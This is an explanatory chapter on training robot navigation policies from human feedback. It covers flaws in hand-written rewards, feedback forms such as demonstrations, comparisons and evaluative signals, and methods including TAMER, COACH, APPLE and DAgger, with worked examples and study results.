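# Learning Robot Navigation from Human Feedback

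## What a navigation policy learns from, and why written rewards go wrong

Robot navigation is the problem of getting a machine from one place to another through space it shares with obstacles, vehicles and people. Cars, delivery robots, powered wheelchairs and drones all have to solve it. Engineers can program the behaviour directly or train it. A robot in training can learn from a formula that scores what it does, or from people who drive it themselves, take control when it errs, or judge how it moved. The main reason to learn from people is that engineers have had trouble writing the formula.

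### The basic terms, on a crowded pavement

A delivery robot carrying groceries along a busy pavement is always in some *state*, which includes its position and speed, the line of the kerb, the people nearby and where they are heading, and the address it has to reach. Several times a second it takes an *action*, such as setting a forward speed and a turning rate. The *policy* is the function that maps what the robot senses to its next action, and in current work it is usually a neural network. The sequence of states and actions from shop to doorstep is a *trajectory*.

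A *reward function* is a formula that scores each moment of behaviour, and the total along a trajectory is the *return*. *Reinforcement learning* adjusts a policy by trial and error, mostly in simulation, to raise its average return. Many of its algorithms also learn a *value function*, which estimates the future return from a given state, or after a given action in that state. This helps because consequences arrive late. A robot that steers into a narrowing gap between two prams loses no reward in the first second, but a good value function already assigns that state a low value, since trajectories from there tend to end with the robot stuck or touching someone.

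*Imitation learning* needs no reward. A person steers the robot, and the policy learns to reproduce the person's choices. The simplest form, behaviour cloning, is supervised learning on recorded pairs of state and action.

### What engineers write down

A typical hand-designed reward for the delivery robot has four terms. At each step:

reward = a × (metres gained towards the goal) − b × (1 if the robot hits something, otherwise 0) − c × (change in turning rate since the last step) − d × (metres of intrusion into someone's personal space)

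The engineer chooses the weights a, b, c and d. The progress term gives the learner a signal at every step, whereas a bonus for arriving would come only at the end. The progress term has to count metres lost as well as gained, or the robot could collect points forever by driving in circles. The turning term discourages weaving, and the last term keeps the robot from brushing past people.

Published rewards follow this pattern closely. In *Human-Human & Human-Robot Interaction Transformer (H2INT) for Robot Navigation* (2026), the robot gets 10 points for reaching its goal, loses 20 for hitting a person, and gains 4 for each metre of progress. It also loses a little at each time step and receives a growing penalty once it comes within 0.25 m of somebody. *Learning Social Robot Navigation By Sensing Human Legs* (2026) makes the personal-space penalty rise with the robot's speed. Even *EvoNav*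 (2026), which has language models write the reward, prompts them with the same components.

The weights in a written reward can set a trade-off between progress and safety that no engineer would knowingly accept. Suppose a robot earns 1 point per kilometre of progress and loses 50 for a collision. If a shortcut through a street market saves 1 km, and the robot uses the time to travel another kilometre on its next delivery, it earns one extra point. The shortcut therefore raises the robot's expected daily score as long as it adds less than a 1-in-50 chance of hitting someone. A fleet of 100 such robots, each covering 20 km a day, would earn 2,000 points for progress, so it would score higher than a fleet left in the depot as long as it had fewer than 40 collisions a day.

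### An audit of published driving rewards

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) applied this kind of arithmetic to real cases. They collected 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving, published from 2017 to 2020, and examined ten closely, writing to the authors when details were missing. Only one of the ten papers gave its reward, discount factor, time step and stopping conditions in full. The review describes the field before large-scale simulated training, but its checks apply to any reward.

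There are eight. Four expose outright faults:

- The formula rewards a way of driving instead of an outcome, which is *reward shaping* without a guarantee that it leaves the best policy unchanged.
- It ranks two trajectories in the opposite order from the one people agree on.
- It tolerates more risk than people do.
- It has a loophole that the trained policy exploits.

The other four are warning signs: outcomes missing from the formula, outcomes counted twice, weights tuned by trial and error, and an incomplete description of the task.

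Thirteen of the 19 papers used reward shaping. They rewarded cars for overtaking, or penalised them for changing lanes or leaving the lane's centre. These rewards usually encourage sensible driving, but when a pedestrian steps off the kerb and the safe move is to change lanes, a penalty for changing lanes discourages it.

For the ranking check Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. Nine rewards contained enough detail for the calculation, and seven of them gave the crash the higher total. One of the seven came with CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. As Knox and colleagues list its weights, each metre of progress earned a full point and the worst possible collision damage cost 0.00002. (Another of the nine came from a racing video game, which they exempt from real-world standards.)

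The risk check brings in a third trajectory, the successful trip, and asks at what success rate p the formula would be indifferent between driving and staying parked:

return(parked) = p × return(success) + (1 − p) × return(crash)

With illustrative returns of −5, 10 and −10, p is 0.25, or one success for every three crashes. On a 1 km route, that is a collision every 0.83 km. Knox and colleagues compared the figures for the nine rewards with American crash statistics, and none of the nine required safer driving than they estimate for a legally drunk 16- or 17-year-old. Even under the strictest reward, a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as that teenager would have scored better by driving than by standing still. The size of a collision penalty matters only relative to the reward's other terms. This reward deducted at least 500 points for a collision, but it also deducted one point for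 every second on the road, so a car that stood still for two minutes lost 120 points.

An early policy crashes constantly, so if the penalty for crashing is heavy, the best thing it can learn is to stand still. Knox and colleagues acknowledge this problem and propose either starting from a policy that already drives tolerably or raising the penalty in steps during training until it reaches its true weight. All eight teams that described their design process had instead adjusted the reward weights until the trained car looked right, which fits the reward to one algorithm, one simulator and one length of training.

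Recent rewards for robots among pedestrians do little better on the same checks. *End-to-End Safe Social Navigation via Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Perception* (2026) gives 1 point for reaching the goal and takes away 0.5 for hitting a person and 0.05 for hitting an obstacle. Leaving aside its small progress and turning terms, a robot that hits two people for every goal it reaches would score the same as one that never sets out. *A New Trajectory-Oriented Approach to Enhancing Comprehensive Crowd Navigation Performance* (2025) uses +1 and −0.25, which raises the number to four people per goal. *Balancing Progress and Safety* (2025) describes how a common flaw in driving rewards leads to disaster even when a single stationary obstacle blocks the way.

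These figures are calculated from the reward formulas and don't measure how trained robots behave. Under all of these rewards, a trip without a collision still scores higher than a crash, so training reduces collisions wherever they are easy to avoid. The size of the collision penalty relative to the other rewards matters when moving safely takes longer. Designers can also add protection outside the reward. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) gives 25 points for success and deducts 15 for striking a pedestrian or cyclist, but handles risk separately from the reward.

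### Programmed rewards at their best

A reward with obvious faults can still train an excellent driver. The strongest recent example is *DriveZero* (September 2026), a system from the carmaker Xiaomi that uses no human trajectories as training targets. Its engineers first trained a small "teacher" policy by reinforcement learning, starting from random weights. The teacher received a map and the positions of other road users instead of camera images, and practised in up to 196,608 simulated worlds at once, built from recorded traffic scenes. This took about 21 hours on 96 graphics processors. The engineers then had the teacher drive from each recorded scene and trained a camera-only planner to reproduce its trajectories.

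The teacher's reward adds 0.5 for reaching the goal and subtracts 1 for a collision. For leaving the road, it subtracts an amount that starts at 2 and depends on speed. The reward also includes six quality scores between 0 and 1, for crossing lanes, lane centring, kerbs, comfort, time to collision and speeding. The formula multiplies these scores together so that a smooth ride cannot make up for tailgating.

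On NAVSIM, a benchmark that scores short planned trajectories on recorded scenes, the camera-only planner reached 95.3 against 94.8 for the human driver. In the nuPlan simulator, with surrounding traffic following its recording, the teacher beat the replayed human drives on all three test sets, by margins of 0.5 to 4 points. (The margins are far wider when the traffic reacts, but a replayed human cannot react back.)

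This reward would also fail Knox and colleagues' risk check. A flawless 22-second run earns at most 1.5 points, a parked car earns about 1 if it gets full marks for quality, and a crash halfway through earns about −0.5. Driving therefore matches staying parked, on average, when one run in four ends in a crash. The trained teacher does far better than that, with collision scores in nuPlan of 97.4 to 98.9 out of 100. This is probably because a skilled driver can nearly always avoid a collision while losing few points, and the policy becomes that skilled with enough simulated practice. This is a serious answer to the risk check, at least for ordinary traffic.

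The planner's lead over the human on NAVSIM comes from progress, where it scored 92.5 against 87.5. The human scored a perfect 100 for avoiding collisions, staying on the drivable area and time to collision, and the planner fell slightly short on all three. The planner also learned to predict the benchmark's own score and picks the trajectory with the highest prediction. So the result shows that the system is better than a person at satisfying a particular written formula, one that favours progress. Scene for scene, training on the teacher's trajectories gave a slightly lower score than training on human ones, 93.6 against 93.9. The teacher's trajectories gave an advantage (94.4) only when the engineers also had the teacher drive each scene towards alternative destinations, which no recording can supply.

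Another flaw in the teacher's reward formula is that it leaves out red lights. When the engineers added a term for them in a separate experiment, the rate of red-light violations in scenes where the human driver had complied fell from 3.88% to 2.03%. All six nuPlan scores fell as well, because nuPlan does not count red-light violations either, so an engineer who followed the benchmark would have removed the term.

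NVIDIA's *AlpaGym* packages this way of training for others to use. It runs a driving policy in closed loop, meaning that each action changes what the policy meets next, then scores the drives with a reward the user chooses and trains on the scores. The sample reward in NVIDIA's developer guide gives progress a weight of 1, collisions −10, leaving the road −5, and distance from the reference trajectory −0.01. NVIDIA advises users to then add terms for the failures they see in the videos. This is trial and error again, although Knox and colleagues accept it where a failure reveals an outcome that the reward had left out.

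The guide includes no driving results, but *Qwen-Drive-1.0* (2026) reports some from the same simulator. Reinforcement learning cut the rate at which the model left the road from 24% to 12% and made its driving more conservative. The method still takes a lot of computation for large camera-based models, because every trial needs rendered images. According to *OPTED* (2026), nobody has yet shown it working in practice at the scale superhuman driving would require.

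### Goals that resist a formula

Collisions and progress are easy to put in a formula because a simulator can measure them by checking whether two shapes overlap and whether the distance to the goal shrinks. But progress can be a misleading measure. Knox and colleagues point out that a taxi that always stops halfway makes the same average progress as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest, though no passenger would consider the two equal.

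Courtesy is much harder to specify in a reward. Suppose a delivery robot drives between two friends talking on the pavement, with 30 cm to spare on either side. A reward that penalises only distances below 25 cm would not penalise this. Researchers have tried to write such norms down, and the survey *Socially aware navigation for mobile robots* (2025) lists penalties for moving against the flow of pedestrians and for crossing the space between people who are interacting. But each rule covers one norm, has its own exceptions, and must be weighted against all the others.

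Comfort can be scored using limits on acceleration and jerk, but the score can depend heavily on the measure chosen. On the same set of difficult NAVSIM scenes, DriveZero's teacher scored about 90 out of 100 on one comfort measure and less than 20 on another. Neither measure would register a passenger's moment of real fear when a driver brakes late but safely, a case Knox and colleagues describe.

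Hand-written rewards can capture only some aspects of style. In *A Heuristic Approach for Performance Tuning in RL-based Quadrotor Control*, Lagos Suarez, Saradagi and colleagues (2026) used one reward to train a fast "acrobatic" drone and a slow "inspection" drone, changing its weights and the conditions that end a training run. This worked because the difference they wanted was in how fast the drone settles at a target point. In *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences*, Merk, Geles and colleagues (2025) studied style as how a manoeuvre looks to an observer, and hand-written rewards agreed with human judgment only 60.7% of the time in their drone experiments.

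People can often recognise good behaviour that they cannot define, and they can convey that knowledge to a robot through three main kinds of signal. In a *demonstration*, a person controls the robot as it should move, and the recording becomes training data. In a *takeover*, also called an intervention, a person takes control from the running policy and later returns it. In a *judgment*, a person watches what the robot did and scores it or picks the better of two trajectories.

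## Choosing the form of feedback

Demonstrations, takeovers and judgments require different skills. Someone who steers a wheelchair badly can still tell a smooth ride from a jerky one. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice*, Najar and Chetouani (2020) distinguish demonstration from advice, which the teacher gives without performing the task. The teacher can guide the robot's next action or comment on its past ones. These comments may be evaluative, which only judge the action, or corrective, which also give the right one.

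| Form | What the person does | What it reveals | Skill it assumes | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Drives the robot through the task | A suitable action in each state on the route | Driving the robot well | The driver is clumsy, or the robot later strays into states outside the recordings |
| Takeover | Watches, seizes control when the policy errs, hands it back | Where the policy goes wrong and what to do instead | Driving well and reacting in time | The person reacts late or stops watching |
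| Comparison | Picks the better of two trajectories | Which is better, but not why or by how much | Recognising good driving | The two look alike, or differ in many ways at once |
| Ranking | Puts several trajectories in order | The better one in every pair | Keeping several trajectories in mind | The list is long and the middle places become guesses |
| Score | Rates a trajectory, or marks how much better one is | The size of a difference | Using the scale consistently | The person's standards drift, or people use the scale differently |
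| Good/bad signal | Presses a button while the robot moves | Whether a recent action was welcome | Constant attention and good timing | Signals come late, or silence is ambiguous |
| Spoken instruction | States how the robot should move | Which aspect of the behaviour to change | Putting a wish into words | The words are vague, or the robot has no matching setting |

A project can use several forms of feedback. In *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, Mehta and Losey describe how these forms complement each other on robot arms. Demonstrations outline the whole task, corrections refine one part of a motion, and rankings compare repeated attempts.

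### A common formula

To combine different kinds of feedback, an engineer needs to relate them all to the same unknown reward function. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) does this by treating every input as a choice that the person makes, often implicitly, because it leads to higher reward. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) summarises the idea as picking an option from a choice set. For a comparison, the set contains two trajectories; for a demonstration, it contains every trajectory the person could have driven; and for an emergency stop, it contains stopping the robot and letting it carry on.

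People make mistakes, so the formula makes better options more likely without making them certain:

P(c | θ) = exp(β × R(c, θ)) / Σ exp(β × R(c′, θ))

The sum runs over every option c′ in the choice set. θ is the unknown parameters of the person's reward function, R(c, θ) is the total reward of the behaviour that option c leads to, and β measures how reliably the person chooses well. The choice is random at β = 0, and the person almost always picks the best option when β is high. With two options, the formula becomes the Bradley-Terry model, the usual basis for learning from comparisons.

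Suppose a delivery robot can pass between two friends talking on the pavement or take a longer way round. The engineer thinks the person judging the robot is equally likely to value courtesy or speed. The detour is worth 2 points more than passing between the friends if the person values courtesy, and 1 point less if they value speed. With β = 1, a person who values courtesy picks the detour 88% of the time, and one who values speed picks it 27% of the time. When the person picks the detour, Bayes' rule raises the probability that they value courtesy from 50% to 77%. If they pick it again, the probability rises to 91%.

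The same calculation can include other forms of feedback. Mehta and Losey give the standard version, which multiplies the likelihoods of the demonstrations, corrections and rankings, assuming the three types of feedback are independent once θ is known.

The result depends on correctly listing the options the person could choose from. A wheelchair user may swing wide round a door frame because the joystick is too coarse for a tighter turn. If the listed options include the tighter turn, the user will wrongly appear to prefer wide turns.

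### How much one answer can carry

The number of possible answers limits how much information each answer carries. A comparison has two answers, so it carries at most 1 bit, as Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021) point out in *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*. There are 24 ways to order four trajectories, so a ranking of four carries at most log2(24), or about 4.6 bits. Identifying one reward function among 1,000 candidates therefore takes at least ten comparisons (20 clips to watch) or three rankings of four (12 clips).

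An answer provides the most information it can only if all the possible answers were equally likely beforehand and the person makes no mistakes. If the person picks the wrong trajectory one time in five, a comparison provides at most 0.28 bits of information.

Demonstrations can carry far more information than comparisons or ratings. Ten seconds of driving, with ten commands a second and five commands to choose from, could carry up to 232 bits, although most commands repeat the previous one and add little. According to Bıyık's *Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback*, comparisons and ratings are easy to give, but a robot may need many more of them, while demonstrations take expertise that most users lack.

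A slider can add information to a comparison by recording how much better one trajectory is. The slider that Wilde and colleagues tested had 21 positions, so each answer could carry at most 4.4 bits. In two studies, 18 and 14 participants taught a robot arm to serve a drink. After ten answers, reward functions learned from the slider predicted people's further slider answers better than reward functions learned from a choice of "A", "B" or "about equal". But participants found the plain choice easier, and their ratings of the resulting trajectories did not differ significantly between the two methods.

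### TAMER: predicting the person's signal

Evaluative feedback is a good or bad signal, or a score, that a person gives while watching the robot act. Giving it takes no driving skill, but interpreting it is hard. The obvious method, treating each signal as a reward in ordinary reinforcement learning, can teach the robot to go in circles. If a person praises the robot each time it turns back towards the path, it can earn more praise by leaving the path and returning. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) cites earlier research in which such loops often appeared. According to *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the central theoretical contribution of this line of work is the recognition that human feedback is not an ordinary reward.

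Knox and Stone (2008), in *TAMER*, avoided the loops by having the robot maximise only the next signal. (Knox later led the audit of driving rewards.) Their method works as follows:

1. The person watches the robot and sends positive or negative signals.
2. The program matches each signal to recent actions. People usually react 0.2 to 0.8 seconds late, so for a fast-moving robot it divides the signal among the actions in that window.
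3. Supervised learning fits a function H(s, a), which predicts the signal the person would give for action a in state s.
4. The robot takes the action with the highest predicted signal.

At a narrow doorway, for instance, H might predict +0.8 for slowing down, −0.1 for stopping and −0.6 for maintaining speed, so the robot slows down. TAMER does not add up future signals because it assumes that the person's feedback already accounts for consequences. Someone who sees the robot speeding towards the doorway will object before it hits the frame.

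The first test was Tetris, where the program cleared more than 50 lines on average by its third game. The best programs trained without a person took about ten times as long to learn. A later version, Deep TAMER, represents H with a deep neural network. According to *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019), an agent trained this way outperformed its trainers, which suggests that people can teach a skill beyond their own level if they can recognise it.

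### COACH: judging relative to current behaviour

TAMER assumes that a person gives the same feedback for the same action in the same state throughout training. MacGlashan and colleagues tested this assumption with online workers who trained a virtual dog to cross a grid to a goal without stepping on green squares. Workers rated each step on a slider from −50 to 50. Each worker was told that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task. In the first two rounds, the "bad" dog walked straight through the green squares, the "alright" dog took a safe detour, and the "good" dog took the shortest safe route. In the third round, every dog took the detour.

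The first step of that last round was identical for everyone, but the average feedback was +9.8 after bad behaviour, −18.3 after alright behaviour and −10.8 after good behaviour. People rewarded the detour when it was an improvement and punished it otherwise.

MacGlashan and colleagues propose that such feedback resembles the *advantage*, a standard quantity in reinforcement learning:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

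Here Q is the value of taking action a and then following the current policy, and V is the value of following the policy from the start. Suppose scraping the frame of a doorway has a value of 0, creeping through has a value of 6 and passing smoothly has a value of 10. Creeping has an advantage of about +6 when the robot nearly always scrapes the frame, but about −4 once it nearly always passes smoothly. An action's advantage approaches zero as the robot comes to take it every time, which fits the way trainers stop praising behavior the robot has already learned.

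The dog study supports the idea that feedback depends on earlier behaviour better than it supports this exact formula. A dog that repeats its usual detour has an advantage of zero, yet workers punished it the most on average. They may have been judging the dog against what they thought it should have learned by then.

COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) uses the signal to change the policy directly. If f is the feedback and α a small learning rate, each update to the policy's parameters is:

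change = α × f × (gradient of log π(a | s))

The gradient points in the direction that makes the action more probable, so praise makes the action more likely, criticism makes it less likely, and silence changes nothing. If the feedback equals the advantage, the policy converges to a local optimum. The program applies each signal to an earlier action to allow for the person's reaction time, and keeps a fading record of past actions so that one signal can affect several of them.

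One of the researchers used COACH to train a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot that chose among five actions every 33 milliseconds. It learned each of five behaviours in under two minutes, such as following a ball or going back and forth between a ball and a cylinder. With TAMER, it learned only the three simpler ones and tended to forget what it had learned earlier.

TAMER forgets because it estimates how much reward the trainer will give each action. If a burst of praise has raised its estimates to +10 for staying still and +5 for moving forward, one later +1 for staying still lowers the first estimate and can make the robot move. With COACH, any praise strengthens the action. This was a favourable test for COACH, though, because the trainer knew the method and chose teaching strategies that suit it, and the robot relied on image features designed for those two objects.

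If people do judge a robot relative to its current behaviour, old signals also go out of date. A person may praise an action in the first minute of training and criticise the same action an hour later, so engineers should be careful about pooling signals recorded at different stages.

### APPLE: tuning an existing planner

A person can also use good and bad signals to adjust a conventional navigation system. *APPLE* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) leaves the steering to a classical planner, which computes each movement from a map and laser readings. Such planners have settings, including top speed and the distance to keep from obstacles, and settings that suit an open hall work badly in a tight passage. APPLE uses TAMER's approach to choose among several sets of settings. It predicts the person's feedback on each set from the laser scan and the goal's direction, then gives the planner the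 set with the best predicted feedback.

One author trained a wheeled Jackal robot on a crowded obstacle course for about 30 minutes, over ten runs. He pressed a button when the robot did badly, and the program counted each half second without a press as approval. The average time to cross the course fell from 143 seconds with the default settings to 75 seconds after training. On a course the robot had not trained on, it fell from 151 to 84 seconds.

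Most of that improvement probably came from the available settings. Four of the five sets came from an earlier system that learned them from human takeovers. That system chose among the same sets by how closely the surroundings matched its recordings, and it crossed the two courses in 80 and 86 seconds. APPLE's lead over it is small for five runs per condition. Button presses helped the robot choose among good settings, but Wang and colleagues found that APPLE usually fails to learn without a reasonably good collection to start from.

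In separate simulations, a program stood in for the human and gave 2.5 million scores based on the robot's speed towards the goal. The robot learned clearly better from scores with three levels than from scores with two, and finer scales mostly added little. Counting silence as approval saves effort, but whenever a tired person looks away, the robot learns as if they had approved.

### Reading the person's face

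*Teaching Drones on the Fly* (Pollak, Salfinger and Hummel, 2022) replaced the button with facial expressions. Sixteen volunteers taught an emulated drone to match three commands to "find the hammer", "find the book" and "find the bottle". After a volunteer chose a command in a web app, the app played a video of a drone flying to one of the objects, and the volunteer then reacted in front of a webcam for five seconds.

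Software estimated the probabilities of seven facial expressions and combined them into a reward. Happiness had a weight of +3, surprise +1, a neutral face 0, disgust and fear −2, and anger and sadness −3. A face classified as 60% happy, 30% neutral and 10% surprised would give a reward of 1.9. For each command, the program tracked the average reward for each object and chose the object with the highest average.

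The program learned all three commands in 57% of the 21 completed sessions, which guessing would achieve once in 27 attempts. It learned none in fewer than 10%. Volunteers also labelled each reaction as positive or negative, and a simple statistical model predicted these labels from the facial expressions with a 20% error rate. Positive and negative expressions were easy to tell apart for only some people.

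The task in this study had three possible answers and a pause for each reaction, and did not involve teaching a drone to fly. A person watching a real flight might frown for unrelated reasons, such as the sun or a phone message. Facial expressions may suit occasional choices among a few answers, but the study gives no reason to use them for steering.

### Setting a policy's weights with words

Instructions work best when the robot already has settings that correspond to them. *Learning Adaptive Multi-Objective Robot Navigation with Demonstrations* (de Heuvel, Sethuraman and Bennewitz, 2024) trains a policy that receives a list of weights along with its sensor readings. During training, the reward for reaching the goal and avoiding collisions stayed fixed while the weights on style varied. The policy learned to drive under many combinations of weights, so a user can change its style without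 retraining it.

Few people can express their wishes as a list of weights. *Interpreting Context-Aware Human Preferences for Multi-Objective Robot Navigation* (Sethuraman, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to derive the weights from users' requests. A model that handles images and text describes the scene, including the type of room and any people in it. A language model turns the user's request into a written rule, such as keeping further from people in the kitchen. The user can read and edit these rules. Another language model converts the rules that apply to the scene into four weights between 0 and 1, for efficiency, distance from objects, distance from people, and speed.

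Twenty-four participants looked at pictures of rooms, said how a robot should move there, and rated the rules and explanations produced by two language models on a seven-point scale. Mistral Large averaged 6.35 for its rules and 5.88 for its explanations, compared with 6.08 and 5.29 for GPT-4o. The participants never saw a robot act on their preferences, so these ratings show that the rules made sense to them, but not that they would have liked how the robot moved.

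The researchers tested the driving separately, with five runs per condition. When they asked a Toyota service robot to keep away from people, its average distance from them rose from 1.01 to 1.25 m in an office, from 1.42 to 2.01 m in a kitchen and from 0.94 to 1.23 m in a supermarket. When they asked for efficiency in the kitchen, the path shortened from 3.26 to 2.96 m, but average speed fell from 0.24 to 0.09 m/s. The trip would therefore have taken about 33 seconds instead of 14, which is probably not what someone who asks for an efficient route wants.

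A new request took about 19 seconds to pass through all three models. At 0.2 m/s the robot covers almost 4 m in that time, which is longer than the routes it drove without any request. Newer models may be faster, but this design suits lasting preferences better than urgent warnings. It also cannot handle requests that its four weights don't cover, such as "don't drive between people who are talking".

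### How the screen changes the answers

The way a trajectory is shown to people may affect how they judge it. In *The Impact of VR and 2D Interfaces on Human Feedback*, De Heuvel, Marta and colleagues (2025) had 31 people compare the same 25 pairs of simulated trajectories three times, once in virtual reality, once in a video from above, and once in a video from a bystander's viewpoint. This gave 2,325 comparisons.

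When people judged the same pair in two different interfaces, they gave the same answer only 67% to 69% of the time. Nobody judged the same pair twice in one interface, so the change of interface may not be what caused the disagreement. If people made a mistake one time in five in either interface, their two answers would agree 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2).

The pattern of disagreements is better evidence of an effect. When people changed their minds between interfaces, they tended to prefer shorter, straighter routes in the videos, sometimes closer to the bystander, and wider curves in virtual reality. The researchers did not test this pattern for statistical significance. They also trained one policy on the answers from each interface. The policy from virtual reality kept an average minimum distance of 1.33 m from the person, compared with 1.20 m for the policy from the overhead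 video. Because there was only one policy per interface, some of that gap may be due to chance in training.

Participants felt more confident in virtual reality, and 81% ranked it the most useful interface. This does not show that their answers were more accurate, because nobody compared them with reactions to a real robot. Using one interface throughout a project is a sensible precaution, as is repeating some pairs to measure how consistent people are. For questions about personal space, virtual reality is probably better, because people can sense how close the robot comes.

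### A decision procedure

Three questions narrow the choice:

1. **Can the person drive the robot well?** If so, start with demonstrations, which carry the most information per minute. If not, start from an existing planner or a pretrained policy and ask for judgments.
2. **Can the setting tolerate mistakes while the robot learns?** If a mistake means a bumped cone, let the robot drive. A skilled driver can take over when it errs, and anyone else can send good and bad signals. If a mistake could injure someone, collect judgments on simulated or recorded trajectories instead.
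3. **Is the goal a matter of taste?** If so, use comparisons, adding a slider if people can manage it. Where the policy already has suitable weights, let each user set them in words. If everyone agrees on the goal and a sensor can measure it, as with collisions, write it into the reward or enforce it with a safety filter.

Demonstrations followed by takeovers suit a delivery robot in a closed yard with a trained operator. A powered wheelchair user with a tremor cannot demonstrate precise steering and could be hurt in a collision, but only they can say what feels comfortable. For this user, the engineers should begin with a planner that already avoids obstacles, have the user compare simulated rides, and let them adjust the chair's driving by voice once it is in daily use.

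## Learning from demonstrations

An operator who sends a delivery robot ten commands a second produces 36,000 state-action pairs in an hour. Engineers can train a policy to copy the commands, which is called behaviour cloning, or they can try to infer what the operator was aiming for and have the robot pursue that.

### Behaviour cloning

For continuous actions such as speed and turning rate, the usual loss is the average squared error over the n recorded pairs:

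loss = (1/n) × Σ ‖π(sᵢ) − aᵢ‖²

Here aᵢ is the operator's action in state sᵢ, and π(sᵢ) is the policy's action in the same state. If the operator turned at 0.3 radians per second and the policy outputs 0.1, that pair adds 0.04 to the sum. When the robot chooses from a short list of commands, such as left, straight on and right, engineers usually prefer the *log loss*, which is the negative log of the probability the policy gives to the operator's choice.

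Learning from demonstrations is an old method that can work with very small networks. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen et al., 2018) describes ALVINN, a Carnegie Mellon project from the 1980s whose network drove a vehicle across North America. The network used five hidden units to turn a 30-by-32 camera image into a steering command.

Training with squared error works badly when demonstrations differ in the same situation. If half the demonstrations go left around a lamp post and half go right, the action with the lowest average error is to drive straight at it. This is one reason many current robots use *diffusion policies*, which produce an action by gradually removing noise from random numbers and can represent both routes.

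### Why small errors compound

A cloned policy learns only from states the operator visited, and a good operator rarely gets into trouble. Suppose the policy steers slightly too far right in a corridor, bringing the robot a little closer to the wall than the operator ever drove. The policy has no examples from there, so its next error is likely to be larger, and the robot drifts further from the recorded states, a problem called distribution shift.

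Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state how bad it can get. Let a trip last T steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and let ε be the probability that the policy picks a different action from the expert in the states the expert visits. Then:

cost of cloned policy ≤ cost of expert + T²ε

At each of the T steps, the policy has up to an ε chance of making its first mistake, which can spoil all the remaining steps. With ε = 0.01 and T = 100, the bound allows 100 units of extra cost, which guarantees nothing because a trip of 100 steps cannot cost more than 100. The expected cost is about 37 if every step from the first mistake onwards costs 1, compared with 1 if each mistake spoils only its own step.

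DAgger, the algorithm that Ross and colleagues propose, comes with a better guarantee:

cost of DAgger policy ≤ cost of expert + uTε + a constant

The new quantity u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert chooses every action after it. With u = 1 and the same values of ε and T, the middle term is 1 instead of 100.

The comparison depends on several conditions. In the DAgger bound, ε measures errors in the states the learner's own policies visit. These may be harder to handle than the expert's, so a policy with 1% error on the recordings may have a higher error there. The number of training rounds must also grow roughly in proportion to uT. Finally, the expert must be able to recover from the learner's mistakes. A wheelchair that drifts towards a wall can steer back, so u is small, but if one wrong turn wrecks a drone, u can be close to T and DAgger's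 advantage disappears.

### DAgger step by step

The name stands for "dataset aggregation". The algorithm collects the expert's answers in the states where the learner needs them:

1. The expert demonstrates the task, and the engineers train a first policy on the recording.
2. The current policy drives the robot. In early rounds the program may execute the expert's action at some steps, with a probability that shrinks from round to round, because poor policies wander into states that later ones will never see.
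3. For each state the robot visits, the expert supplies the action they would have taken.
4. The engineers add these pairs to all the earlier data and train a new policy on the whole collection.
5. After repeating steps 2 to 4 several times, the engineers keep the policy that performs best in validation.

Ross and colleagues first tested DAgger on a racing game whose track floats in space, so a badly steered kart falls off. A person provided the correct steering for each image, about 1,000 images per lap. Behaviour cloning did not improve with more laps, because the expert's laps were nearly all alike and contained no recoveries. The DAgger policy hardly ever fell after five rounds and never after fifteen. In a second game, the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before reaching obstacles. Its demonstrations never included getting unstuck, so the character trained by behaviour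 cloning often got stuck against obstacles.

### A drone in the forest

*Learning Monocular Reactive UAV Control in Cluttered Natural Environments* (Ross, Melik-Barkhudarov et al., 2012) applied DAgger, previously used in games, to a real 420-gram drone. The drone flew forward among trees at a fixed speed and altitude, on a light tether, with a single forward-facing camera. The policy controlled only its sideways velocity.

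The software divided each image into a 15-by-7 grid of overlapping windows and computed 58 numbers for each window. Thirty described the direction of strong edges, 15 the local orientation of texture, 8 the strength of texture, and 5 the *optical flow*, or how fast the image was moving, which is higher for nearby objects. The researchers left out colour because it changes with the light. They added nine inputs for recent commands, sideways drift and deviation from the original heading. The policy multiplied each of these roughly 6,100 numbers by a learned weight and added up the results.

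In the first round the pilot flew the drone. In later rounds the policy flew, and the pilot watched the camera images and moved a joystick to show what the drone should have done. The software recorded these commands without executing them. In an indoor test with artificial trees, after three rounds the pilot no longer had to intervene. The researchers then ran three rounds in a park and three in a dense forest, where they used a newer drone with a sharper camera.

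| | Park | Dense forest |
|---|---|---|
| Tree density | One per 12 × 12 m | One per 3 × 3 m |
| Forward speed | About 1 m/s | About 1.5 m/s |
| Training flights | 1 km | 1.2 km |
| Test flights of the final policy | 800 m | 400 m |
| Average distance per failure | About 50 m | About 40 m |
| The same, ignoring branches, leaves and obstacles outside the camera's view | About 120 m | About 120 m |
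| Pilot's own record while demonstrating | No tree hit in over 220 m | About 80 m per failure |

The policy therefore failed about 20 times per kilometre in the park. In the forest, it failed about 25 times per kilometre, compared with about 12 for the pilot. Some failures may not have been collisions, since the pilot could take over or force a landing first. In a total of 3.4 km of flight, the drone avoided more than 680 trees.

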